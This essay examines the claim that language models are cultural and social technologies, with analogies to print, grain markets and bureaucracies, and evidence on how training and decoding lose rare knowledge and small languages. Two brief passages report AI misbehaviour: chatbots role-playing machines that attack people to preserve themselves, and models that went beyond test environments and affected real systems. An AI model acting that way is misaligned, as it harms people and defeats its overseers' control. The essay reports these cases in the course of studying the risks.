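# What Risks Follow If Language Models Are Cultural Technologies

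## What it means to call a language model a cultural technology

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, groups language models with writing, print, libraries and internet search. She calls all of these cultural technologies, meaning tools that change how people pass on and find what other people have made or learned. Much of the public argument is about whether language models are, or will soon become, intelligent agents, but Gopnik thinks this picture is mistaken. An intelligent agent is a system that perceives a situation, chooses actions and pursues a goal over many steps.

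People who expect an artificial agent worry about what it will want and whether anyone could stop it, while people who see language models as closer to a printing press or a civil service worry about what the models leave out, who owns them and what happens to the people whose work they are built from. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues gave the best-known statement of Gopnik's view in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science* in March 2025. They argued that the story of superintelligent agents "actively distracts from the real problems and opportunities" of the technology.

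### How developers train a model

Developers build a model in two stages. In pre-training the model works through an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token which really came next would have got a higher probability. Multiplying these probabilities along a passage gives the probability of the whole passage:

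p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Training looks for the parameters that make the real text as probable as possible, which is the same as maximizing the sum of the log probabilities of its words. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician who co-wrote the *Science* article, points out in a longer commentary on it, *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), that this way of scoring pushes a model to reproduce the distribution of the text it learned from. Suppose that in job letters the words "I am writing to" continue with "apply" 70% of the time and with "enquire" the other 30%. A model scores highest when its probabilities match those frequencies. If it gives "apply" a probability of 0.7, its average score is 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3, or about −0.61, compared with −0.76 if it gives 0.9 and −0.69 if it gives 0.5.

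A language model replies to a prompt by sampling from its estimate of what text could follow. Most prompts never appear word for word in the training text, so the model has to treat different-looking passages as alike, which statisticians call smoothing. Smoothing allows a sensible answer to a question that nobody has asked in quite that form, and it also determines which differences the model ignores. On Shalizi's account, this is part of the reason these models are lossy, meaning that they lose information and the original text can't be fully recovered from them. Another part is that the parameters take up far less room than the text. A model can recite passages that appeared many times in its training text, but it can't reproduce the whole.

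A model that has only been pre-trained continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, the developer adjusts it using human ratings of its answers, written principles, or rewards for success at tasks. Farrell and colleagues stress that the ratings take the labour of tens of thousands of employees, so human judgement enters the product along with human text. Shalizi describes post-training as a way to "tilt" the distribution away from that of the original text. He makes this point only in a footnote, but it deserves more attention. A reward for working code depends on whether the code runs, regardless of whether anyone has written something like it before. "A lossy summary of human text" therefore describes a pre-trained model very well, but it is a less complete description of a model with a great deal of post-training.

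### From Gopnik's early statements to the *Science* article

Gopnik came to the idea from her work on how young children learn. Shalizi thinks he coined the word "Gopnikism" for it in late 2022 or early 2023. He allows that he may have picked the word up from the political scientist Henry Farrell, but Farrell is fairly sure that Shalizi used it first.

Gopnik and two colleagues, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy, wrote the first full academic account. They started from what they call the inverse problem, which is how to work out the structure of a new and changing world from the data that reach us. Children do this by trying things and seeing what happens, whereas a language model has only the text that people wrote after trying things themselves. From this, and from experiments that compared models with children, they concluded that models are much better at imitating than at discovering, and that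 "powerful new cultural technologies" was a better name for them than intelligent agents. This summary comes from Farrell's August 2025 essay, *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean*.

The popular comparison of ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web comes from a 2023 *New Yorker* essay by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang. JPEG is a file format that shrinks a photograph by discarding fine detail. The opened file shows an approximation that looks right at a glance, and a viewer often cannot tell from it which details were in the original photograph. Farrell and colleagues use the phrase "lossy JPEGs" and credit Chiang. They also argue that models produce false statements with apparent confidence, which engineers call hallucinations, because a model has no conception of truth or falsity and simply samples text. They add that developers can take practical steps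 to reduce these errors.

*The Golem vs. Stone Soup* (Gopnik, 2024), an invited talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, compares two stories about AI. In the first, the golem, a clay creature of Jewish legend, comes to life and slips out of its maker's control. Gopnik hears this story in most talk about AI, but she prefers the second, in which travellers promise a village soup made from stones, and the villagers add carrots, onions and a chicken until the soup is very good. In this analogy, the algorithms are the stones, and the villagers who give the soup its flavour are the people who wrote the text, labelled the data and rated the answers. "Stone Soup AI", an essay from February 2025, made the same argument in print. In the passage that the programmer Willison (2025) reproduces, Gopnik credits cultural technologies with "an important role in increasing human capacities", so she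 does not use the term to belittle the models.

The *Science* article followed a few weeks later, with Farrell, Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans as her co-authors. It is an argument about how to classify a technology and reports no new experiment, so much depends on the definition. Every technology is cultural in the weak sense that people teach it to one another. Shalizi reserves the term for a technology that changes how people teach and pass things on, as sound recording did. By this definition, steam power was not a cultural technology, even though it transformed culture. Wikipedia is one, though Farrell and colleagues allow that its effects may turn out to be limited. Classifying language models as cultural technologies therefore does not settle how large their effects will be.

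### Why "social" as well as "cultural"

A library catalogue helps readers find books without changing them, whereas a language model can turn an ornate essay into plain prose, add metaphors to a simple argument, or blend a thousand cover letters into a new one. To account for this, Farrell and colleagues also compare language models to what they call social technologies, arrangements that coordinate many people by summarising what those people know, want or do. Their main examples are markets, bureaucracies and elections. A market price condenses an enormous number of facts about production and demand into a figure that a buyer can act on without knowing any of them. A government form sorts people into categories that an official can count. These summaries lose detail, but they let people use information that was too scattered to use before.

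The comparison draws heavily on the work of Herbert Simon, who trained as a political scientist and helped found AI research. He treated firms and government departments as systems that process information, much as a computer does. Shalizi retells a story from Simon's memoirs that shows how literally he meant this. In January 1956, Simon and Allen Newell had designed the Logic Theorist, a program for proving theorems, but their computer had not arrived. So they wrote the program's parts on index cards and handed them to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students. Each person carried out the instructions on a card when another part of the program called for it, and the group proved the theorems without anyone having to understand the proof.

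In this literature, "social" also means that a language model connects its user to the people whose writing it was trained on. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job letter enters into a relationship, through the machine, with the thousands of applicants whose letters it learned from. Someone who asks for a line of code is drawing on the people who used to answer questions on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. The user sees none of these people and has the illusion of dealing only with a machine. But researchers with access to the model and its training text can trace an output back to the documents that influenced it most, as Farrell and Shalizi point out in *AI as Social Technology*, a long essay of May 2026.

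Shalizi adds a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun between intelligence, which belongs to each person and dies with them, and intellect, the shared stock of methods and conventions that intelligent people leave behind. Barzun's example is the alphabet, which took great intelligence to invent but is used by millions who could never have invented it. The rigid pattern of scientific papers is useful in a similar way, because a reader who knows it can find the list of chemicals at once. Language models have absorbed nearly all such conventions. If they make people smarter, Shalizi expects them to do it by giving people access to this stored intellect without the usual training.

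### A positive claim and a negative one

People who call language models a "cultural technology" usually mean both that the models transmit and reorganize human knowledge and that they are not agents. These two claims need different evidence.

The positive claim is hard to dispute because it follows from how developers train the models. Someone who expects superintelligence within five years could accept all of it.

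The negative claim is much stronger, and its supporters state it at different strengths. Farrell and colleagues first say that people should not view models "primarily" as agents, which allows that models might be agents in some lesser sense. Later they call models "fundamentally different from intelligent agents" and predict that scaling, the practice of adding data and computing power to existing designs, will not change this. For them, an agent can do what humans and other animals do: perceive and act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and design new goals. This list is demanding, since a program that pursued a goal somebody else had set would fail on the last item, even though it would count as an agent in the everyday engineering sense.

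Shalizi goes further than the joint article. He says that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, do not reason or plan, and lack even the kind of goal a thermostat has. In his view, telling a model to "be an agent" only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. He thinks fearing that such models will grow into uncontrollable minds is as sensible as having nightmares about library card catalogues turning feral. By May 2026, Farrell and Shalizi were calling it a "category error" to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

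Calling a language model a cultural technology does not imply that it isn't an agent. People also get most of what they know from other people, and they are still agents. The definition of a cultural technology covers only how a thing affects the passing on of knowledge, so the claim that language models are not agents needs separate arguments, which critics dispute.

Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not one day have the abilities on their list, since human brains have them. As of March 2025, they judged all existing systems to be far from having those abilities. They considered how to handle such future systems a legitimate debate, but a separate one from the debate about the effects of large models now and in the near future.

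Their other concession is that calling language models a cultural technology, though it can sound reassuring, "increases rather than decreases" the models' potential impact. Their reason is that print, markets and bureaucracies were among both the causes and the effects of the upheavals of the 18th and 19th centuries. They do not claim to know whether language models will matter as much.

### Where supporters disagree

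Farrell's August 2025 essay sorts the people who treat language models as cultural technologies into four camps. He warns that he belongs to one camp, may have misread the others, and has surely exaggerated some of the differences. He declines to say which camp is right.

His own camp is Gopnikism. Its members are interested in culture as a store of useful information about the world, most of which people originally learned by experiment. They ask how faithfully models pass this information on and where the models distort it.

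The camp that Farrell calls interactionist, which follows the work of Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier, studies how people receive ideas. It holds that ideas survive when they suit the habits of the human mind, and that people reshape them in the retelling until they do. One such habit is seeing agents everywhere, even in storms and clouds. The anthropologist Scott Atran uses it to explain why belief in gods is so common, and chatbots trigger it too. Interactionists disagree about how worrying this is. Mercier, with Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, expects less harm from AI misinformation than many people do, partly because humans are good at spotting the flaws in what others tell them. Two other scholars whom Farrell cites fear that people will miss a model's errors. The model produces the likeliest-sounding answer and has no intention to deceive, so its mistakes can seem more plausible than the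 truth.

The literary theorist Leif Weatherby, whose book *Language Machines* represents the structuralist camp, thinks both of these approaches start in the wrong place. He regards language as a system whose most important properties don't depend on the world it describes or the minds of its speakers. In his view, a model that captures this system is producing culture, even though it has never touched anything. That lack of physical experience is Gopnik's chief complaint about language models, but Weatherby finds it the most interesting thing about them. He worries about a bureaucracy that can turn any data into a verbal summary, and any language into data, with a single prompt.

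The last camp differs most from Gopnik on agency. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan, with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, describes a chatbot as a player of roles. A person playing twenty questions picks an object before answering, but the model doesn't. Many objects remain compatible with its answers until the last question forces a choice, and many characters likewise remain open to it until the conversation narrows them down. Science fiction is full of machines that attack people to save themselves, so a chatbot with a suitable prompt will play one. They deny that this exposes a hidden self with its own agenda, though a chatbot that could act on real computer systems might do just as much harm without one. Shanahan is also reluctant to draw a sharp line between agents and everything else, and he expects the difference between playing a role and meaning it to blur as such systems engage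 more directly with the world.

The four camps agree on the positive claim but disagree about the negative one. A Gopnikist thinks the negative claim is true and important, while Shanahan doubts that the categories it relies on will hold.

### What Gopnik has said in 2026

Gopnik herself has not changed her position. The announcement of her 2026 talk at the HowTheLightGetsIn festival, *Human minds are not machines*, describes large models as an important new cultural technology and people as explorers who learn by "experimenting, playing, and caring". *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (Gopnik, 2026), published in July in a Microsoft magazine, adds a third story, about a digital child, to those of the golem and the stone soup.

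The fullest record is a report by the John Templeton Foundation, online by March 2026, of an evening in Los Angeles at which she spoke to film-makers, writers and scientists. When asked what would change her mind, she described a system that could "explore the actual external world" on its own and revise its beliefs based on what it found. She said that would be closer to the intelligence of a two-year-old. Her answer gives people a way to check part of the negative claim, but a system could do a lot of damage without being able to learn autonomously.

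Several guests said afterwards that Gopnik might be underestimating the risks of AI in life-and-death decisions. That same week, there had been news of the American military using AI to help plan attacks. Gopnik replied that she did not mean to minimize the stakes, and that the golem story draws attention away from the real worries. She proposed legislation as the remedy, observing that anyone who wants to open a hot-dog stand has to go through all sorts of regulations. For AI, the John Templeton Foundation report mentions payment for the people whose work trains the models, liability rules for misinformation modeled on libel law, and some way to address the power of the few companies that control the infrastructure.

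## How the comparison with libraries, markets and bureaucracies yields a list of dangers

The worries Gopnik raised in Los Angeles about unpaid authors and the few companies that control the infrastructure have a long history. Writers quarrelled with publishers, and farmers with grain merchants, long before computers existed. People who call language models cultural technologies draw most of their list of dangers from such disputes. They identify which feature of the older technology caused the harm, then check whether language models have it.

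Farrell and Shalizi's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Social Technology*, turns this comparison into a method. It starts from coarse-grainings, simplified representations that keep some features of a complex thing and drop the rest. Macaques, for example, signal submission to one another, and the signals add up to a rough ranking of who would beat whom, so no animal has to remember every fight. Large societies need coarse-grainings that work among strangers, such as prices and census categories. For each coarse-graining, Farrell and Shalizi ask what information it discards and who gains or loses power as a result. The two answers are connected, because a different simplification would usually favour different people.

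### Print and library catalogues

Print fits the comparison awkwardly, because a printed book reproduces its text exactly. Information is lost before printing, when publishers turn down most manuscripts, and afterwards, when librarians reduce each volume to an author, a title and a few subject headings. Readers can't use the catalogue to find anything the headings leave out. Print mainly changed who had access to texts. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026) recounts how the printing press spread translations of the Bible, which helped bring about the Reformation at the expense of the church's authority.

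Farrell and colleagues infer an economic danger from print. Authors and distributors need each other, but each profits when the other's work is cheap. Digital copying had already upset this bargain and hurt local newspapers. Farrell and colleagues expect language models to make the conflict worse, because the models process all the available writing at once and few companies own them. Print also gives reason to fear misinformation, although it helped spread the ideas of the Enlightenment.

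### Markets and the grain trade

A market price can omit costs that fall on people other than the buyer and the seller. The price of fuel, for example, may not include the cost of carbon emissions until a government adds it with a tax.

Farrell and Shalizi's best example of a market simplification comes from the historian William Cronon's account of nineteenth-century Chicago. Distant buyers could not inspect grain, so a national market needed standard grades, and honest traders benefited from them. But each grade covered a range of quality. Suppose top-grade wheat has to score at least 80 out of 100 (the numbers are invented). A farmer whose wheat scores 76 gets the lower price, and a farmer whose wheat scores 84 gets the same price as one whose wheat scores 80. The owner of the grain elevator, the warehouse that buys from both, can mix equal amounts of the two, sell the whole lot as top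 grade, and profit from differences in quality that the grades don't record.

The farmers felt that the elevator owners were stealing from them, but they struggled to organize against a system that looked technical and was hard to explain. Farrell and Shalizi expect people to have similar trouble with language models, with even more reason, because grain grades had names, while the internal categories a model forms during training may not match any human concept. People harmed by those categories may be unable to say what was left out. This is still a conjecture. A convincing modern case would need a group in the farmers' position and someone in the elevator owners' position, who can profit from what the model's summary leaves out.

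### Central banks and bureaucracies

The *Science* article uses central banks before 2008 as its example of a simplification that went badly wrong. The banks followed the financial economy through a few key variables, such as inflation. This brought apparent stability, but they paid little attention to the housing market, where the trouble that set off the global financial crisis was building up. The example shows how a simplification can seem to work for years while a problem grows in the part it leaves out. It can't establish that this neglect was decisive, because the crisis had other causes, including reckless lending.

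Farrell and Shalizi find the same weakness in language models. Training a statistical model to do well on average means accepting worse results in rare situations, and the model may give no sign that it has met one. The computer scientists Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, whose work the essay cites, argued that a human clerk can use an odd case to rethink what a rule is for, while an automated system applies the boundary it has already learned, possibly with high confidence. Daniel Berliner, a political scientist, sees a similar problem when officials use language models to digest public comments on policy. The models are good at grouping common complaints but poor at picking out unexpected ones, which are often the reason for asking the public.

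Farrell and Shalizi decline to predict who would gain power if leaders used a language model to assess their subordinates. Chinese leaders have rewarded provincial officials according to figures such as economic growth, and the officials learned to manipulate the figures. Under Mao, false harvest statistics contributed to a famine. Subordinates assessed by a language model could similarly doctor the documents given to the model.

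The comparison also points to benefits. Branches of the American armed forces use such different terminology that the Department of Defense runs a programme to standardize it. Language models translate well between bureaucratic dialects. Farrell and Shalizi think the benefits would probably far outweigh the costs, even though some differences in wording reflect real differences in how the branches work.

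### Why accurate answers can still make a group worse off

These harms fall on groups and institutions, but most tests of language models work at a much smaller scale. *SHARP* (2026), a fairly careful benchmark for social harm, scores a model's answers to many prompts on four dimensions of harm. It reports the average score, how much the scores vary, and how bad the worst ones are. But the variation is across prompts, so a model would get the same result whether ten people or a hundred million relied on it.

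The number of users matters because people who copy the same model make the same errors. Suppose a thousand people vote on a yes-or-no question, each has a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent. Usually between 570 and 630 of them will be right, and the chance that the majority is wrong is about one in ten billion. Now suppose they all copy a language model that is right 80% of the time. Each person is now more likely to be right, but they all vote the same way, so the majority is wrong one time in five.

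If more than one voter in six copies the model, its errors usually become the majority's errors. When the model is wrong, everyone who copies it votes the wrong way, so all the correct votes must come from independent voters. If 60% of those are right, a group of 1,000 needs more than about 833 independent voters to reach a correct majority.

| People who copy the model | Average chance that a voter is right | Chance that the majority is wrong (counting a tie as wrong) |
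| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60% | about 1 in 10 billion |
| 100 | 62% | about 0.07% |
| 200 | 64% | about 19% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 20% |

A test of single answers would record only the improvement in the middle column.

This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence, though, and real people already read the same newspapers and learn from the same textbooks. If all thousand had previously copied a newspaper that was right 70% of the time, switching to the model would cut the majority's error rate from 30% to 20%. If there were three models with independent errors, and a third of the voters followed each, the majority would be wrong about 10% of the time. The size of the danger therefore depends on how independent people's judgements were beforehand and how alike the models are, both of which researchers can measure.

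People can also lose their independence without copying answers. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns of "monocultures" in which AI systems favour certain ways of gathering information, framing problems and evaluating evidence. People who relied on such systems could each do their own research and still make the same mistake.

Harm to a group can also build up without any newsworthy event. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, borrow an example about American law schools from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. Before rankings became dominant, applicants typically read about the schools' missions, visited campuses and worked out what they wanted from a legal education. Afterwards they could rely on the ranking without asking what "best" meant to them. No applicant was injured, and many must have saved time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fear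 a similar loss when people ask a model to settle what a disputed word means. They distinguish the harm to people who no longer do the interpreting, the errors in the answer, and the effect on a society's shared vocabulary. Testing the answers could catch the errors but not the other two.

### What current risk catalogues cover

Existing lists of AI risks include some of these harms. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has entries for the loss of human agency and the concentration of power, alongside one for AI systems that pursue their own goals. Its entry on the loss of "consensus reality" describes personalized misinformation that leaves people in separate bubbles, whereas in the voting example everybody agrees on a wrong answer. *Unmitigated* (2026) uses the repository's descriptions to study how the world's largest companies respond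 to AI risks, so any gap in the definitions carries over into that research.

Experts also disagree about whether anyone can prevent the loss of a shared reality. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant argued that markets, democracies and international law could not function without a shared reality. Another comment was that nobody has a viable defence, and a third was that companies could limit access for vulnerable people.

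*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers less of this ground than the 2025 edition. It is limited to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues want it to complement broader assessments, such as the work of a United Nations scientific panel. Their chapter on systemic risks deals with jobs and human autonomy, and briefly with the quality of the information people receive. They also write that small losses of autonomy could accumulate across economic and political systems until they cross a threshold. They call this "highly speculative" and say that researchers lack methods to detect or measure such aggregate effects. That is a fair account of the evidence, but without such methods researchers would still have to call the harm speculative even if it were already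 happening.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) comes closer to addressing risks to a whole population. One of its five categories covers effects on employment, education and independent judgement, which tend to accumulate "rather than appearing in a single incident". It rates the current harm from these effects as limited and recommends long-term monitoring. Its overall assessment draws mainly on model tests, expert opinion and media reports of incidents and hazards, which rose from about 2,700 in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025. Model tests and incident counts are poor at detecting slow harm, so the low rating is only weak evidence that the harm is small.

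A Bank of Korea study cited by the World Internet Conference found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026. Industries with high exposure to AI accounted for 268,000 of the jobs lost. Even with administrative records, the bank could not separate the effect of AI from other changes in hiring.

*Astra* (2026), a taxonomy of AI risks in India's digital public goods, has rules that exclude most of these harms. It leaves out the long-term erosion of human thinking and shared knowledge because there is no evidence of it yet in the systems it covers. It counts the concentration of data and computing power only where it "surfaces as an observable safety incident". The grain farmers' complaint might never have counted under this rule, though a regulator has good reason to want a specific event to investigate.

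### How an analogy can mislead

Farrell and Shalizi say they are not testing their approach against the rival one or predicting the future, so it is unclear how anyone would find out that one of their comparisons was wrong.

Some of the comparisons are too loose to be proved wrong. The sociologist Max Weber feared that markets and bureaucracies would make life uniform, while the philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that trade would expose people to other ways of living. Farrell and colleagues cite both men and leave open whether language models will make culture more uniform or more fragmented. Because the analogy allows either result, researchers can use it to decide what to measure but can't predict the outcome from it.

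The choice of examples also matters, because people remember the simplifications that ended in disaster. Jansson describes a simplification that did not end that way. Most Western music now uses equal temperament, which only approximates the exact ratios between notes, so that musicians can change key and different instruments can share a standard. If most simplifications turn out like this one, the loss of information in language models is a poor reason for alarm on its own.

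A comparison also misleads when the new case lacks the feature that caused the old harm. A buyer who knew only the grade of some grain could not use the grade to recover the details it left out, but a user can ask a language model for the exception or the minority view. The comparison with grain holds if models fail to supply such details however people ask. If models reliably supply them on request, the comparison overstates the problem, because the loss is in the default answer, which developers can change.

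In other respects, the comparison with older technologies makes language models look safer than they are. In 2023 a school district in Iowa used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue for books that depict "sex acts", which a new law prohibited. When an institution settles the meaning of a disputed term, the decision usually has identifiable authors and can be appealed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that a model's answer typically lacks these safeguards. Models are also so cheap and easy to use that a single interpretation can spread widely.

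The method has a larger gap for systems that act. Library catalogues can't break into computers, so their history contains no such danger. The World Internet Conference puts loss of control in a separate category and cites cases in which models went beyond their test environments and affected real systems. Farrell's essay *Understanding AI as a social technology* partly answers this by arguing that markets and bureaucracies already seriously harm people without having any intentions. But a bureaucracy traditionally acts through its staff, who can refuse an order or raise the alarm, while a model with access to computer systems can carry out some actions without staff.

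## How rare knowledge and small languages are lost in a model's answers

A chatbot's ability to supply an exception or a minority view on request depends on how much of the long tail has been lost. The long tail is the many facts, languages, styles and views that each appear rarely in the training text, and it contains most of what people have written about. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing what models learn from Wikipedia, groups the people, places and things in the encyclopedia by how often its articles link to them. Of these, 99.7% fall outside the most popular group.

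### What never reaches the model

The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much of it is online. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but barely appears on the platforms that supply most training text, while Icelandic, with about 320,000 speakers, has a disproportionately large presence there, according to *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025). Some knowledge has no written form, so a model that learns from text can't contain it until somebody records it. *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* (2026) describes knowledge in India's indigenous communities that exists mostly as speech and storytelling.

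Developers then filter the collected text, because much of the web is spam or duplication. Many filters are statistical programs that identify a page's language or rate its quality, and they have been trained on few examples of small languages. A program trained on little Wolof, a language of Senegal, may classify a good Wolof page as gibberish. English would still have plenty of text if a filter wrongly discarded half its pages, but a language that started with a few thousand pages might not.

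The next step, tokenization, cuts the remaining text into tokens. Developers usually build the list of possible tokens from the most frequent character sequences, so a common English word gets its own token, while a word from a small language breaks into several fragments. If a sentence took 20 tokens in English and 60 in translation, a company that charges by the token would charge three times as much for the translation, and the model could take in only a third as much text in that language at once. The model also has to learn the language from fragments that carry little meaning on their own.

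### Why training favours common facts

Pre-training optimizes a model's total score over all its training text, so a fact that appears in 10,000 documents counts for roughly 10,000 times as much as a fact that appears in one. The model has limited parameters in which to store both. Kandpal and colleagues showed in 2023 that models answered questions about a person or thing far more accurately when many training documents mentioned it. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) confirms the pattern in models whose training text is public, which lets researchers count the mentions directly.

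The most detailed recent measurements come from Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million scholarly works, to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked whether each reference existed, another model judged its relevance, and the two results gave a quality score between 0 and 1. For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

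quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The ratio of the two coefficients means that when a topic has a tenth as many works, a model needs about twice as many parameters (10 to the power 0.46/1.48) to do equally well.

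Small models filled gaps in their knowledge with common material. One with a billion parameters produced nine references on political science, eight of which were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Another gave an author the surname Smith in all 24 topics. Larger models were better at recalling less-cited papers. The papers that an 8-billion-parameter model recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for a 405-billion-parameter model from the same family.

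The formula explains about 60% of the variation in quality, so other differences between models matter too. Smith and colleagues could not see the training text, so they used the number of scholarly works as a stand-in. Smith co-founded the checking service, but his co-authors tested it separately against human reviewers and found that it never passed a fabricated reference as real.

### How post-training favours typical answers

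Suppose 90% of sources give one account of an event and 10% give another. A pre-trained model that learned these frequencies exactly, and gave one account per answer, would give the minority account 10% of the time. Post-training often lowers that share. Even when two answers are equally correct, human raters tend to prefer the one a pre-trained model was already more likely to give, according to research summarized in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026). Collecting more ratings doesn't remove this bias, because the raters' preference for typical answers is part of what the ratings measure.

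Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) measured the effect with simple choices in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%, and it answered A in all 200 trials. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of trials.

They also followed OLMo-2, a model whose developers published every stage of its training. They measured the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the intended and actual probabilities. It is 0 for a perfect match and 0.3 for the A-and-B example. Across five tasks, the average distance was 0.236 after pre-training. It rose to 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after training on comparisons of better and worse answers, and 0.442 after training with rewards for correct solutions. Further pre-training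 doesn't seem to increase the distance. A version of another model, Qwen2.5, with trillions of extra tokens of ordinary pre-training was slightly closer to the targets than the original.

Picking random numbers is an unusual task, and other researchers disagree about which stage of training reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which learning from example answers preserved variety and learning from preferences reduced it. After preference learning, between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, got answers that all meant the same thing. This is appropriate when a question has one right answer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also reports cases in which a model's answers were more varied than the target and fine-tuning brought them closer to it. The loss of minority answers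 is therefore common after post-training, but developers can reduce it.

### How decoding sharpens the result

Decoding is the step that turns a model's probabilities into actual text. Most systems have a setting called temperature, written T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

q_i = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. If the majority account has a probability of 0.9 and the minority account 0.1, the minority account then appears in 0.01/(0.01 + 0.81), or about 1.2%, of answers. If the system always chooses the most likely answer, the minority account never appears.

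| Temperature | Share of answers that give the 10% account |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 25% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 0.7 | 4.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% |
| Likeliest answer always chosen | 0% |

Decoding compounds the effect of post-training. If post-training has already cut the minority account from 10% to 1%, a temperature of 0.5 reduces it to about one answer in 10,000. Raising the temperature can't always undo this. In some of the tests by Jang and colleagues, the most likely answer was more than a million times as probable as the next. They calculate that restoring a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but GPT-4o's developer allows at most 2. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) cites a broader estimate by Yang and Holtzman that post-training cuts the number of plausible ways to continue a text at each step from about 12 to about 1.2.

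The example treats each account as a single choice, which is a simplification because real systems choose one token at a time. An answer can also mention both accounts, and a good answer to a contested question usually should. If the minority account is false, most users will be glad to lose it. Losing it does harm when it is correct, or when the disagreement itself is worth knowing about.

*Against 'softmaxing' culture* (Mwesigwa, 2025), a short position paper, names the problem after softmax, the function that converts a model's raw scores into probabilities. It argues that softmax privileges frequent expressions and suppresses rare ones, so that people mistake what is probable for what is culturally appropriate. The warning about that mistake is useful, but softmax at a temperature of 1 does not push a minority account below its share of the training text, because pre-training scores a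 model on how well it matches that share. Post-training and low temperatures, both of which developers choose, cause most of the suppression.

### The argument of "Losing our Tail, Again"

Rare forms can disappear from a large language too. In *Losing our Tail, Again*, Vanmassenhove (2025) asks whether the statistical tails of language, which contain its rare forms, are as dispensable as the tails our ancestors lost through evolution. Her main example comes from her earlier work on machine translation. English "president" can become *président* or the feminine *présidente* in French, and the systems chose the masculine form disproportionately often. When the researchers repeatedly trained systems on such output, the plural *présidentes* vanished. French speakers need that word to describe a group of female presidents, but a statistical system cannot distinguish a rare form that the grammar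 requires from a rare mistake.

Vanmassenhove's larger argument is that language models will push language towards regular patterns, as people do, but without people's reasons to invent. People learn language from limited input and with limited memory, which leads them to favour regular patterns. They also keep inventing, because they want to be understood, to name new things and to mark which group they belong to. She cites an estimate that English vocabulary grew by more than 70% in fifty years. Older technologies such as print and spell-checkers already favoured some forms over others, but people still did the writing. Now that models write text themselves, she thinks the loss of variety will build up as new models learn from the output of old ones.

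She draws this conclusion from other people's experiments and presents it as a critique of current systems that might not apply to future designs. She also concedes that more practically minded researchers might see the same flattening as useful standardization. Her argument is weakest when it moves from models to people. French speakers who see *président* too often in translations still know the word *présidente*, and the language would lose nothing unless they stopped using it themselves.

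### Small languages and local knowledge

The gap in performance between English and African languages is large but uneven. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) gives results for several models on seven tasks in 14 African languages. Every model did better in English than it did on average in these languages. Translation into African languages was especially hard, and Wolof had some of the weakest results. But Gemini 2.0 identified the topic of a text about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. Most African languages are worse off than the 14 tested, since models leave more than 98% of African languages unsupported, according to a count cited in *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (2026).

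Speaking a language is also different from knowing what its speakers know. For *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) wrote 296 questions about kinship, funerals, food, proverbs and similar matters among the Igbo of Nigeria, whose language has roughly 30 million speakers. They drew on community sources, and native speakers checked every question. Eight models first answered by choosing from four options, then explained the answer in a few sentences for a sample of 59 questions.

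The results depended heavily on the format. On the 59 questions, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3% of the time. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of the eight models, the figures were 97.2% and 26.0%. Most models did about as badly on the facts in English as in Igbo, so translation doesn't explain the gap. A model built for African languages did no better than middling general models.

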